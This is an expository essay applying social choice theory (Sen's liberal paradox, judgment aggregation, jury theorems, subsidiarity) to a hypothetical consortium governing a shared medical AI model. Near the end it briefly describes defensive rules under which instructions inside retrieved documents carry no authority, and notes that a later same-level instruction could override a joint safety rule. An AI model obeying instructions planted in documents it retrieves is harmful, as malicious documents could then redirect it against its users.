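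Another reply keeps the rights and gives up the Pareto condition when people's preferences concern one another's affairs. Both members prefer x to y, but the hospital partly wants to keep the module away from the clinics, and the clinics want to convert the hospital. If the group disregards this agreement and applies only the two rights, y ranks above z and z above x, so the clinics get the licence. Sen was sympathetic to this approach and saw the theorem as a reason to doubt that unanimous preferences should always prevail.

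It is still uncomfortable to tell two members that they cannot have what they both prefer because they prefer it for the wrong reasons. Someone would have to judge those reasons, and members would soon learn to present meddling as concern for their own patients.

John Stuart Mill distinguished people's interests from their preferences, so an action does not harm people merely because they disapprove of it. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green, 2019) turns this distinction into a formal criterion, under which a change is permissible if a group of people favour it and it leaves the interests of everyone outside the group at least as well served as before.

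If neither member's actions harm the other's interests, this criterion does not determine who gets the licence. It permits a change from z to y because the clinics want it, from y to x because both members want it, and from x back to z because the hospital wants it. The members could keep cycling through these three options without anyone doing anything impermissible.

Green also proves that, under several assumptions about preferences, Mill's criterion permits exactly the same changes as the Pareto principle. One assumption is that people do not oppose a change that leaves their own interests intact and that everyone else accepts. Both members violate this assumption, because the hospital opposes giving the licence to the clinics rather than to nobody, and the clinics oppose letting the hospital turn it down. If either had respected the other's choice, Sen's cycle could not have arisen.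 Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people who respect each other's choices. A consortium can encourage this respect among its members, but its statutes can hardly require it.

### Rights that come before the vote

In 1974, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Sen's treatment of rights as instructions for ranking options. In Nozick's view, people exercise their rights as they choose, which fixes some features of the world, and any collective choice is then made among the remaining options.

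The hospital declines the module, which removes x, and the clinics accept it, which removes z. Only y is left, so there is nothing to vote on, even though both members prefer x to y.

The clinics get the licence, as they would if the group had limited unanimity, but Nozick's account allows more bargaining. Before either member uses its right, the hospital could promise to take the module if the clinics stay out. The members would then reach option x by agreement, without a rule that presumes the hospital's consent. If they fail to agree, they get an outcome that both consider worse than x, which is the problem that troubled Sen.

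Ungureanu agrees with Nozick that Sen's framework cannot represent rights of this kind, because a ranking of x, y and z does not record what each member did to bring about the result. But he argues that Nozick's solution is inconsistent with Nozick's own theory of natural rights. Nozick also assumes that everyone's rights are already settled, which is a practical problem for the consortium because two members could claim its one licence at once.

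### Authority as what a member can bring about

A later approach, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura traces to Nozick, describes rights by the actions open to each person. It does this using game forms. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (Kroupa and Teheux, 2014) defines a game form as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, a set of outcomes, and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. Unlike a game, a game form does not include the players' preferences.

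For the licence, each member can apply or decline. The game form must also specify what happens if both apply:

| Hospital | Clinics | Outcome if the hospital has priority | Outcome if the clinics have priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies | Applies | x | y |
| Applies | Declines | x | x |
| Declines | Applies | y | y |
| Declines | Declines | z | z |

An effectivity function lists what each group of players can guarantee. A group C is effective for a set of outcomes X if it has some joint strategy that keeps the outcome in X whatever everyone else does. In symbols, with σ for a choice of strategies and o for the outcome function,

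X ∈ H(C) if there is a σ_C such that o(σ_C, σ_others) ∈ X for every σ_others

These are the smallest sets that each member can guarantee:

| | Hospital has priority | Clinics have priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital alone | {x} or {y, z} | {x, y} or {y, z} |
| Clinics alone | {x, y} or {x, z} | {y} or {x, z} |
| Both together | Any single outcome | Any single outcome |

Under both versions, each member can guarantee that it does not hold the licence, but only the member with priority can guarantee that it does. No agreement could give both members that power. Kroupa and Teheux list the conditions under which a game form can produce a given set of powers. One of them, superadditivity, requires that if one group can guarantee an outcome in X and a separate group can guarantee an outcome in Y, the two groups together can guarantee an outcome in both. If the hospital could guarantee x and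 the clinics could guarantee y, together they would have to be able to produce an outcome that is both x and y, which does not exist. The members could use the same condition to check whether a draft agreement includes powers that cannot coexist.

Given the members' preferences, the clinics have every reason to apply if the hospital has priority. Applying gets them y instead of z if the hospital declines, and makes no difference if the hospital applies. The hospital expects this, so it applies too and gets x instead of y. In Sen's framework, this outcome violates the hospital's right, because the group has chosen x although the hospital prefers z. In the game form, nobody has violated any right, because the hospital could have declined but chose to apply.

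If the clinics have priority, the hospital does best to decline and the clinics do best to apply. The clinics then get the licence, although both members would prefer x. They could reach x by agreeing that the hospital applies and the clinics decline, but the agreement would have to be binding, because once the clinics had declined, the hospital would want to decline as well. The rule for simultaneous applications therefore determines who ends up with the module.

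Game forms have a clear advantage when rights conflict directly with one another, a possibility that Gibbard also pointed out. Suppose each site can run version 1 or version 2 of the shared model. The hospital wants to run the same version as the clinics so that the two can compare results. The clinics want a different one so that a faulty update cannot affect both sites. Write (1, 2) when the hospital runs version 1 and the clinics run version 2. If each member is decisive over its own version, the hospital puts (1, 1) above (2, 1), the clinics put (2, 1) above (2, 2), the hospital puts (2, 2) above (1, 2), and the clinics put (1, 2) above (1, 1). These rankings form a cycle without relying on any unanimous preference. In the game form, each member has authority over its own site because it picks the version that runs there, although one of them will always wish it had picked the other version.

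### When a member's choice harms others

Suppose the module misses some urgent cases, so the clinics' patients reach the hospital's emergency department later and sicker. The clinics' use of the module is then no longer their own affair, so Sen's definition does not give them a right to it. Parikh observes that even your sleeping position matters to your wife if you snore on your back, and to your nurse if you can recover only on your belly. If any effect on others ended a member's authority, the members would have almost none, so they have to decide how large an effect must be before a choice is no longer a member's own affair, which requires measuring the effect.

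Mill's criterion leads to a similar answer. The hospital's objection now rests on harm to its interests, so the clinics need its agreement before they start using the module. The hospital's preference would still count if unanimity were limited, because that preference is now about its own patients.

If members can waive their rights, they can bargain over the harm, but bargaining cannot settle who should start with the right. The hospital might offer the clinics more time with its specialists if they give up the module. The hospital would then be compensating the clinics to avoid being harmed, because the clinics started with the right. If the hospital had started with a right to be free of avoidable emergencies, the clinics would have to compensate the hospital.

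For Nozick, the hospital's rights limit what the clinics may do. This works well if the clinics would be deliberately damaging the hospital's servers, but less well if they would only be putting the hospital at risk. If every added risk violated the hospital's rights, the clinics could hardly practise medicine, since any mistake they made might send someone to its emergency department.

A game form describes the powers members have, but not whether they should have them. Parikh gives the example of Sona, who bought a car for $500 and offers it to Ravi for $600. The car is worth $900 to Ravi, so if he buys it, she gains $100 and he gains $300. If Ravi gets a gun and threatens her, he takes the car for nothing and she loses $500. His powers have grown at her expense, even though she can still refuse. The hospital would have similar power over the clinics if only its engineers could disconnect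 them from the cluster.

In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) separate these two sides of a member's influence for procedures in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. They define a person's freedom as their influence on the parts of the outcome that matter to them, and their power over others as their influence on the parts that matter to other people. With one licence, the two are hard to separate, because a member with priority also decides whether the other can have the module. Buying a second licence would increase the clinics' freedom more than any change to the rules.

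When people must divide a set of different objects, some rules are both efficient and resistant to manipulation by groups. Basteck and Lojkine find a trade-off between these rules. If people choose in a fixed order, nobody has more power over anyone else than efficiency requires, but the order determines in advance who has more freedom. If people start with objects and trade them, everyone has a free choice in at least some circumstances, but one person can sometimes have complete power over what another gets.

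Their distinction does not show where a member's authority should end, though. They count an aspect of the outcome as relevant to someone if that person could have a preference about it. Since the hospital has opinions about how the clinics diagnose patients, the clinics' choice would count as power over the hospital even if it did the hospital no harm. The consortium would still need something like Mill's distinction to separate choices that injure a member from choices the member merely has an opinion about.

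### Institutions and persons

Sen's proof applies equally to people and hospitals, but the reasons for granting them rights are different. Someone who paints their walls pink has to live with the result, whereas a hospital's diagnoses affect its patients rather than the hospital itself. An institution's preferences also come from a vote or a managers' meeting. When the clinics' staff voted on drafting replies to patients, 55 were against and 45 were in favour, so respecting the clinics' decision means overruling those 45.

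Mill extended his principle to groups. As Green explains, he held that people should be free to act together if they are unanimous and do not damage the interests of anyone outside the group. Institutions rarely meet either condition. The clinics' staff disagree with one another, and their patients, who are outside the group, have a great deal at stake in the decision.

The clinics still have a good case for their own authority. Regulators and patients hold them responsible for the care they give, and it would be unfair to blame them for decisions the hospital imposed. They know their patients better than the other members do, and they may have joined on the understanding that they would keep control of rural care. (Expert bodies may claim authority over findings of fact for a different reason, which is that they are competent to establish them.) Pettit's view of freedom also supports the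 clinics. If the hospital could overrule them at will, rural patients with no other clinic nearby would depend on the goodwill of managers in the city. But the clinics' authority protects these patients only if the clinics are accountable to them.

These arguments all justify the clinics' authority by what it does for people, so that authority should be open to review in a way that a person's choice of wallpaper is not. The case for it would weaken if the clinics stopped listening to their patients. Some communities would reject this reasoning because they see control of their own health records as part of governing themselves, and they might feel the loss of that control even if outsiders made better decisions. Such a community's claim is closer to a person's claim to make personal choices, although the community would still have to justify it to members who disagree with its leaders.

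A person who waives a right normally gives up something of their own, but an institution's waiver can give up other people's protection. Under Gibbard's rule, the hospital would test a module it distrusts on its patients to keep that module out of the clinics. It can reasonably trade away computing hours, but it should not trade away its patients' protection from a tool its own doctors consider unsafe.

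Each patient also has a right that limits the clinics' authority over the module. If a woman does not want the module to read her scan, neither the clinics' staff nor the hospital should override her refusal by vote, because it concerns her own body.

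## Findings of fact and the bodies competent to make them

A patient can refuse to let the module read her scan whether or not it reads scans well. How well it reads them is a question of fact, and a vote cannot change the answer. The clinics' judgment that the module misses urgent cases can be false, unlike their preference for letters in large print.

Groups often have to make several judgments that bear on one another. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give the example of a promotions committee that judges whether a candidate is qualified, has enough experience and will get on with colleagues, and then whether to promote them. If those three criteria are the only ones, the committee cannot coherently judge that the candidate meets them all and should not be promoted.

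### Majorities that contradict one another

Suppose the consortium has agreed to suspend the model if, and only if, it has a fault and the harm to patients is serious. After a run of bad advice about doses, the members judge the case like this:

| | Does the model have a fault? | Is the harm serious? | Are there grounds to suspend? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University | Yes | No | No |
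| Clinics | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The university has found a fault but thinks the harm is slight. The clinics have seen serious harm but blame staff who entered patients' weights incorrectly. Each member's view is consistent, yet a majority finds a fault, a majority finds serious harm, and a majority denies that there are grounds to suspend.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges. Pettit later called it the discursive dilemma and showed that it can arise without any legal rule linking the questions. Majorities can even accept every premise for a conclusion that everyone rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the guard is effective and two think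 the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects one of these claims, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority voting can produce a contradiction exactly when the questions include three or more statements that cannot all be true, but could be if any one were dropped. "The model has a fault", "the harm is serious" and "there are no grounds to suspend" are three such statements. Condorcet's cycle has the same structure, with statements such as "X is better than Y".

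### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Suppose each voter answers every question without self-contradiction. With two or more voters and a set of questions like the consortium's, no rule can satisfy universal domain and anonymity, now applied to sets of judgments, together with two further conditions:

- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are complete and consistent, so it too answers every question and never contradicts itself.
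- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The table above is enough to prove this for three voters. Anonymity and systematicity mean that the group's judgment on a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. Two members accept that there is a fault, two accept that the harm is serious, and two accept that there are no grounds to suspend, so the group must accept all three statements or reject them all. Accepting them all is a contradiction. Rejecting them all is too, because completeness then commits the group to saying that there is no fault, that the harm is not serious and that there are grounds to suspend. With the 300 staff, a tie is enough. If 150 say there is a fault and 150 say there is not, the group must accept both statements or neither.

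Under this result, as under Arrow's theorem on rankings, a group must choose which condition to give up. It can give up universal domain if its members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority's judgments are then those of the person in the middle. The consortium's members can't be lined up this way, because each is alone on one question, and on that question the person in the middle would have opponents on both sides.

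The consortium could also leave some questions unanswered. Accepting only statements with more than two-thirds support would prevent contradictions here, but with three members, all of them would have to agree. The consortium would then make no finding, and the model would keep giving advice about doses.

Using probabilities also avoids outright contradictions, but averaging them can distort what people believe. Suppose two panels regard the fault and the harm as unrelated. One gives each a probability of 90%, and therefore gives both 81%. The other gives each 10%, and therefore gives both 1%. The averages are 50% for each and 41% for both, but if the two were unrelated, the probability of both would be only 25%. The averages therefore imply a link between the fault and the harm that neither panel believes in.

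### Voting on the conclusion or on the reasons

Most practical solutions give up systematicity by treating some questions differently from others. *Group knowledge and group rationality* (List 2005) compares several. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on whether there are grounds to suspend. Under the premise-based procedure, it votes on the fault and the harm and derives the conclusion. The distributed premise-based procedure also starts from the premises, but assigns each to people who specialise in it, so it gives up anonymity as well.

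| Procedure | Fault? | Serious harm? | Suspend? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion-based | No finding | No finding | No |
| Premise-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distributed: university judges the fault, clinics the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distributed: clinics judge the fault, university the harm | No | No | No |

If the members voted only on the conclusion, the engineers would not know whether to look for a fault or train staff to enter weights correctly. Voting on the premises gives the consortium reasons that it can publish and check, but someone has to decide what counts as a premise. If the members voted first on the fault and then on the grounds to suspend, they would find a fault but no grounds to suspend. They would then have to infer that the harm was slight, even though two of the three think it was serious.

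The premise-based procedure also encourages strategic voting. The university believes that there is a fault but no reason to suspend the model. If it votes that there is no fault, only the hospital still votes that there is one, so the model stays on. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the university gains nothing by voting dishonestly. Assigning the question of harm to clinicians and the question of fault to security staff removes this opportunity because nobody judges both questions, although either body can still misreport its own finding.

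### How often a panel is right

Facts provide a way to compare procedures that preferences lack, which is to ask how often each procedure reaches the truth. The oldest result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each judge is right with the same probability r, greater than one half but less than 1, and their judgments are independent once the true answer is fixed. A majority of an odd number of judges (three or more) is then right more often than any one judge, and its reliability approaches certainty as the panel grows. For three judges, it is

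r³ + 3r²(1 − r)

If three judges decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the reverse holds for judges who are worse than a coin toss, and the majority is less accurate than a single judge. If three judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

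In the next example, the same three judges, each right 70% of the time on each premise, decide whether to suspend the model, and their errors on the two premises are also independent.

| What is true | Chance that one judge alone suspends | Chance that a vote on the conclusion suspends | Chance that votes on the premises suspend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault and serious harm | 49% | 48.5% | 61.5% |
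| Only one of them | 21% | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Neither | 9% | 2.3% | 4.7% |

Voting on the premises catches more of the cases that call for suspension, while voting on the conclusion causes fewer needless suspensions. The difference grows with the size of the panel. A judge recognises that the conditions hold only when right about both premises, which happens 49% of the time. If a very large panel voted on the conclusion, a majority would therefore almost never support suspension when it was warranted, whereas votes on the premises would almost always lead to the right answer. List calculates that judges must assess each of two premises correctly about 71% of the time before a large panel can safely vote on the conclusion alone.

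Specialisation can raise reliability further, but it leaves fewer people to judge each question. List calculates how much more reliable specialists must be to make up for this. If 50 people who are each right 60% of the time divide into two groups, each person needs to be right about 64% of the time on their group's question. If they start at 75%, they need to reach about 83%. If 52 people who start at 75% divide among four questions, they need to reach 91%, so a consortium should hesitate to split a large, competent panel into many small ones.

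Weighting votes by expertise can help much more when expertise is very uneven. Suppose a security specialist is right about faults 90% of the time, and two clinicians are right 60% of the time. A majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time, worse than the specialist alone. The best weights are proportional to log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the probability that a member is right. This gives the specialist 2.20 and each clinician 0.41, so the specialist outvotes the other two together. A majority of three such specialists, judging independently, would be right 97.2% of the time. If the consortium also had three clinicians who were equally good at judging the harm, the two panels would both be right 94.5% of the time.

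### When judges make the same mistakes

These gains depend on independence. Suppose that half the time all three judges adopt a single view, which is right 70% of the time, and otherwise judge independently. Their majority is right 74.2% of the time instead of 78.4%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of independent votes among N judges whose votes have a correlation of ρ:

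N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In this example ρ is 0.5, so three judges count as 1.5 independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would count as just under two.

Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same errors. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors, and many expert panels, base their views on one shared body of evidence. If the cluster's log has recorded the wrong version of the model, 20 engineers who read it correctly will all reach the same wrong conclusion. An influential colleague, studied in *Bridging Dependence* (2026) as an "opinion leader", has a similar effect. If two clinicians on a panel of three always follow the third, the panel is only as reliable as the third. Dietrich and Spiekermann see a fundamental tension between competence and independence in *Jury Theorems* (2016). For example,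 clinicians' shared training makes them better judges of harm but can also lead them to miss the same things.

The consortium might consider using several language models to judge whether its own model has caused harm. Such panels have a poor record of independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language-model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

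Dependence also affects how many votes a panel should require. If missing serious harm is much worse than a needless suspension, the members might let any one of the three 70% judges confirm serious harm. Independent judges would then catch 97% of serious cases. Judges who share a single view half the time would catch only 84%, though they would also raise fewer false alarms. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes by 28 language models on four tasks to choose thresholds that account for shared errors and for how bad each kind of mistake is. A panel of doctors would rarely have judged enough cases together to provide such data, so its members would do better to reduce dependence directly, by examining different evidence and writing down their judgments before they talk.

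### Experts against everyone

Giving each question to its experts can also produce a finding that nobody believes. Suppose the security staff decide whether there is a fault, and the clinicians decide whether the harm is serious. The security staff find a fault but think the harm is slight, while the clinicians find serious harm but no fault. The university's researchers, who decide neither question, agree with the clinicians. The two official findings require the consortium to suspend the model, even though everyone involved thinks there are no grounds to do so.

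Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, prove that this conflict is general and derive Sen's theorem on rights as a special case. They consider rules that give at least two people, or two separate groups, the right to decide one question each. If the questions are connected, no such rule can accept every combination of consistent judgments, respect all unanimous judgments and always avoid contradiction. This holds even if a group's right applies only when its members agree.

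Two questions are connected if some further set of judgments is consistent with an answer to each question separately, but not with both answers together. Here the answers are "there is a fault" and "the harm is serious", and the further judgment is "there are no grounds to suspend". In the proof, one expert body gives the first answer, the other gives the second, and everyone accepts the further judgment. The experts' rights and the unanimity condition then commit the group to all three, which are inconsistent.

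The conflict disappears under certain conditions:

- Someone defers to the experts. If one researcher accepts both findings, she must also accept that there are grounds to suspend, so the opposition is no longer unanimous. One such person is enough in every case, because her own consistent set of judgments contains all the experts' findings and everything on which the group is unanimous.
- Someone is agnostic. A researcher who has no view on the fault or the harm, and would accept whatever the experts found, has no reason to deny that both conditions hold. This works only if the experts' rights cannot contradict each other directly.
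- The experts' questions are unconnected. Security staff could decide whether an intruder has entered the cluster, and clinicians whether a leaflet is out of date, if no other question before the group links the two.

One researcher's deference is enough to satisfy the theorem, but 299 colleagues may still think the suspension is a mistake. Dietrich and List also expect unconnected questions to be rare in practice. The consortium therefore needs to decide in advance whether the experts' findings or a unanimous view should prevail.

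For personal rights, that choice depends on how much a group values liberty, but for expert rights it depends largely on which answer is more likely to be true. Suppose each body acts as a single independent judge that is right 90% of the time on its own question and 60% of the time on the other's. Suppose also that the fault and the harm are unrelated, and that each is as likely to be present as absent. When the security staff affirm the fault and the clinicians deny it, the probability of a fault is about 86%. The probability of serious harm is the same when the clinicians affirm it and the security staff deny it, so there is a 73% chance that both are present and the unanimous view is wrong. If each body is right only 65% of the time on its own question, that chance falls to 31%, and the consortium should trust the unanimous view.

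### Who decides who is competent

In the original judgments, two members say there is a fault and two say the harm is serious. Three of the six ways to assign the two questions to different members lead to suspension. The members should therefore choose the competent bodies in advance, as with voting rules, and state the question each body will answer.

Past performance is the best evidence of competence, but a young consortium will have little of it. A judge who is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten cases right, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 26% chance of getting fewer than nine. Ten incidents are therefore too few to distinguish them reliably. Qualifications and tests on old cases can provide further evidence. The members should also ask what each body stands to lose, because engineers who maintain the model may be slow to find a fault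 in their own work.

How much harm counts as "serious" depends partly on how much risk people will accept, so expertise alone cannot settle it. The members could vote on a threshold and leave the clinicians to determine whether the harm has reached it.

Even a competent body will sometimes be wrong. List and Pettit describe an arrangement in which one person or a small group can resolve contradictions in the whole group's judgments. If enough members think this power has been used badly, they can appeal to an authoritative judiciary. The consortium could similarly let any member appeal a finding to a panel from outside the body that made it.

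A second review by an appeal panel does not always improve accuracy. Suppose the security staff are right 90% of the time and an independent appeal panel is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the staff are right in 69% of cases, so a panel that always replaced their finding with its own would introduce more errors than it corrected. The panel should overturn a finding only for a specific reason, such as new evidence, a conflict of interest or proof that the staff answered the wrong question. It should also look beyond the log the staff used, since rereading misleading evidence is likely to repeat the first mistake.

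If the panel reverses the finding of a fault, the consortium must withdraw the suspension that depended on it. Until the panel rules, someone has to decide whether the model stays off. The clinicians' finding of serious harm is a reason to keep it off for dosing, even before the panel determines whether the model or the data entry caused the harm.

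## Which decisions to make centrally and how much room to leave members

Suppose the appeal panel finds no fault in the model and traces the bad dosing advice to clinic staff who entered patients' weights incorrectly. The hospital doesn't have this problem because its records system fills in weights automatically. The consortium could keep the model off for dosing everywhere, switch it back on everywhere, or let each member decide when its own sites are ready. The panel's finding does not settle who should make that choice.

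### The lowest level that can do the job

Subsidiarity is the principle that authority should rest at the lowest level able to exercise it effectively. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes two arguments for it from the philosopher Andreas Follesdal. The first is that authority works best when a higher body takes over only what lower bodies cannot do well. The second is that communities have an interest in governing themselves on matters that mainly affect them, even when a higher body would be more efficient.

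These arguments can conflict. The hospital's pharmacists might write clearer leaflets for rural patients than the clinics' own nurses do. The clinics could still reasonably want to write their own and accept somewhat worse leaflets. That choice would be much harder to defend for dose limits. Subsidiarity doesn't determine how much quality a community may give up to govern itself, or who judges whether the clinics are "effective".

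The principle can also justify moving a decision to a higher level. For example, no single clinic can check the whole cluster for intruders. Rost would require evidence that the lower level cannot cope, a mandate no wider than that incapacity justifies, and a mechanism that stops the mandate from growing. Rost writes about a hypothetical superintelligent authority, whose superior ability at every task would create constant pressure to give it more to do. The consortium faces a mild version of this pressure because its engineers are better than the clinics at nearly everything technical. Each handover therefore looks sensible on its own, but after ten of them the clinics may have nothing left to decide. If each handover expired after two years, the engineers would have to justify it again.

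### Oates's decentralisation theorem

The economist Wallace Oates gave the argument about efficiency a precise form in 1972. His decentralisation theorem compares two ways of supplying a public service to several districts. Either a central government supplies the same level everywhere, or each district chooses its own. Local choice is at least as efficient under these conditions:

- Each district's service affects only its own residents.
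- The central government cannot supply the service more cheaply.
- The central government supplies one uniform level.
- Each local government supplies the level that is efficient for its own residents.

The proof is that every district could choose the uniform level. If each instead chooses the level that best suits its residents, at the same cost and with no effect on anyone else, total welfare cannot be lower, and it is higher if the districts' efficient levels differ.

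Large print in letters to patients meets these conditions fairly well. Most decisions about a shared AI system fail to meet at least one, because members' choices affect one another and one model usually costs less to run than three.

The uniformity condition is also questionable, because a central body could in principle give each member a different setting. To do so, it would have to know what each member needs, and members would have to accept unequal treatment. The case for local choice therefore depends heavily on the clinics knowing things about their patients that the consortium's council does not.

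### When members' choices affect one another

Suppose the model marks cases as urgent, and a setting from 0 to 10 controls how readily it does so. The hospital wants 2 because false alarms already fill its emergency department. The clinics want 8 because the nearest specialist is two hours away. Each member's loss is the square of the difference between its setting and the one it wants.

Differences between the settings also cause trouble. The clinics send in a patient as urgent, the hospital's copy of the model ranks her case as routine, and staff have to work out which to believe. This is a spillover, an effect of one member's choice on others. Let each unit of difference cost k. If the hospital's setting is h and the clinics' is c, the total cost is

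(h − 2)² + (c − 8)² + k|h − c|

The consortium could impose one setting, leave both members free to choose, or use bounded discretion, in which a joint decision sets limits and each member chooses within them. If members ignore the spillovers, each picks the permitted setting closest to the one it prefers.

| Arrangement | Settings | Loss from unmet wishes | Difference | Total at k = 2 | Total at k = 4 |
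| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One common setting | 5 and 5 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Choice from 4 to 6 | 4 and 6 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Choice from 3 to 7 | 3 and 7 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Free choice | 2 and 8 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

A well-chosen range beats both free choice and a common setting, whether k is 2 or 4. Free choice is the better of those two when k is 2, and a common setting is better when k is 4. The range does best because a member loses little from its first concessions. Moving the hospital's setting from 2 to 3 adds 1 to its loss and moving it from 4 to 5 adds another 5, but each step reduces the harm from spillovers by the same amount.

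If the range extends a distance w on either side of 5, the total is

2(3 − w)² + 2kw

which is lowest at w = 3 − k/2. The best range therefore shrinks as spillovers grow, and once k reaches 6, a common setting is best. A consortium that considered only the two extremes would switch between them at k = 3, where both cost 18. Letting members choose between 3.5 and 6.5 would cost 13.5.

The members will rarely know k precisely, but a moderate error does limited harm in this example. If they choose the range 3 to 7 and k turns out to be 4, the loss is 18, the same as with a common setting. If they choose 4 to 6 and k turns out to be 2, the loss is 12, the same as with free choice.

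A council that knew everyone's wishes could order settings of 3 and 7 directly, but a range has an advantage when circumstances change. Suppose the clinics hire a specialist and now want only 6. The total at k = 2 stays at 10 under the order, but under the range the clinics move to 6 without asking anyone and the total falls to 7.

Members can still exploit the procedure by misreporting what they want before it starts. If the hospital claims to want 0 when it really wants 2, the formula for the best range gives 1 to 7. The hospital can then choose 2, and the total rises from 10 to 11. The consortium could instead drop the range and charge each member k for every unit of difference. At k = 2, the hospital would choose 3 and the clinics 7. But the charge would fall hardest on the clinics, which have the least money, and everyone would have to agree on how to measure k.

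### One model with several sets of rules

Bounded discretion is possible only if one shared system can behave differently at different sites. Engineers have three main ways to arrange this.

Operator instructions are text that the software places ahead of every conversation. The clinics might use them to tell the model to treat chest pain as urgent whenever the patient is more than an hour from a hospital. Instructions cost little, take minutes to change and are easy for other members to read, but models do not follow them perfectly.

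Separate retrieval sources give each member its own library, so the clinics can supply rural protocols and the hospital its own list of approved drugs. Before the model answers, software searches the library and passes relevant extracts to the model. The model can use these extracts as information, but under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), any instructions in them have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. This rule protects users from malicious documents, but it also means that the clinics must write an operator instruction telling the model to follow the protocols it retrieves.

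Local fine-tuning trains the model further on one member's examples. Engineers can store the result as a small add-on to the shared weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, and load it only for that member. Fine-tuning can change behavior that instructions fail to change. But engineers have to test each add-on separately, and usually have to retest and perhaps retrain it whenever they update the shared weights.

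All three methods start from the same weights. If the training data contained few rural cases, an instruction to "think like a rural nurse" will not supply the missing knowledge. The members also cannot include psychiatric notes in the shared training data for one member and exclude them for another. A faulty update reaches everyone who installs it. If the university insists on a new version each month and the clinics want one that has run safely for a year, the cluster has to hold two models.

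These limits, together with the size of the spillovers, suggest a division like this:

| Decision | Effect on other members | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording and print size of letters | Almost none | Each member decides |
| Documents the model searches | Small | Each member decides and publishes its list |
| How readily the model marks a case as urgent | Moderate, because patients move between sites | Joint range, with each member choosing inside it |
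| When to install an approved update | Moderate | Joint deadline, with each member choosing the day |
| Training data and shared weights | Large, because one set serves everyone | Joint decision |
| Security of the cluster | Large, because an intruder reaches everyone | Joint minimum, which members may exceed |

### Limits that a developer sets

A consortium that rents its model from a company inherits limits from that company. OpenAI's *Model Spec* assigns every instruction a level of authority, and instructions at a higher level override those below. In the version of October 2025, the document's own rules fall into five levels:

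| Level of the rule | What can override it |
| --- | --- |
| Root | Nothing |
| System | A message from OpenAI |
| Developer | An explicit instruction from the organisation that builds on the model |
| User | An explicit instruction from that organisation or from the user |
| Guideline | An explicit instruction, or a wish that the context implies |

Root rules mostly forbid things, such as help with catastrophic or illegal acts. If two of them conflict, the model should do nothing. Guidelines are much looser. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing. OpenAI describes the document as leaving all power outside the root rules to the levels below.

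For the hospital, this looks like bounded discretion. As the developer, it chooses within OpenAI's limits, and its nurses choose within the hospital's. The difference is that nobody bound by the limits has a vote on them, since OpenAI makes the final decision and the hospital is only a customer.

OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business in an open market. That is plausible for a note-taking app, but a rural patient with only one clinic nearby cannot switch to another, so competition gives her little protection against that clinic's rules.

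The ordering also has no level for a consortium above its members. Common rules and local rules would both normally reach the model as developer instructions, and when two messages at the same level conflict, the model follows the later one. The clinics could therefore override a joint safety rule by putting their own text after it. The consortium would need to combine the texts and check them for conflicts before they reach the model.

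A company can also change its limits. OpenAI published a new version of the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The new version keeps the nested structure, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes as OpenAI setting the limits, developers directing their applications within them, and users guiding the model within both.

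*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi's comparison of the old and new texts, finds the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" but notes that OpenAI moved the rules on controlling side effects from the root level down to the user level. Under these rules, the model should, for example, prefer reversible steps and keep its actions in proportion to the task. thezvi regrets the change, but cites an assessment by Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no practical difference. A consortium that had relied on the old rules could still put them in its own developer instructions, which users cannot override, provided it noticed the change.

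The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar nesting. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, operators adjust the model within them, and users adjust it within what operators allow. Users keep a few protections whatever the operator wants. For instance, the model should point someone to emergency services when a life is at risk. The clinics' patients might welcome such protections, but Anthropic set them without a vote of operators or patients.

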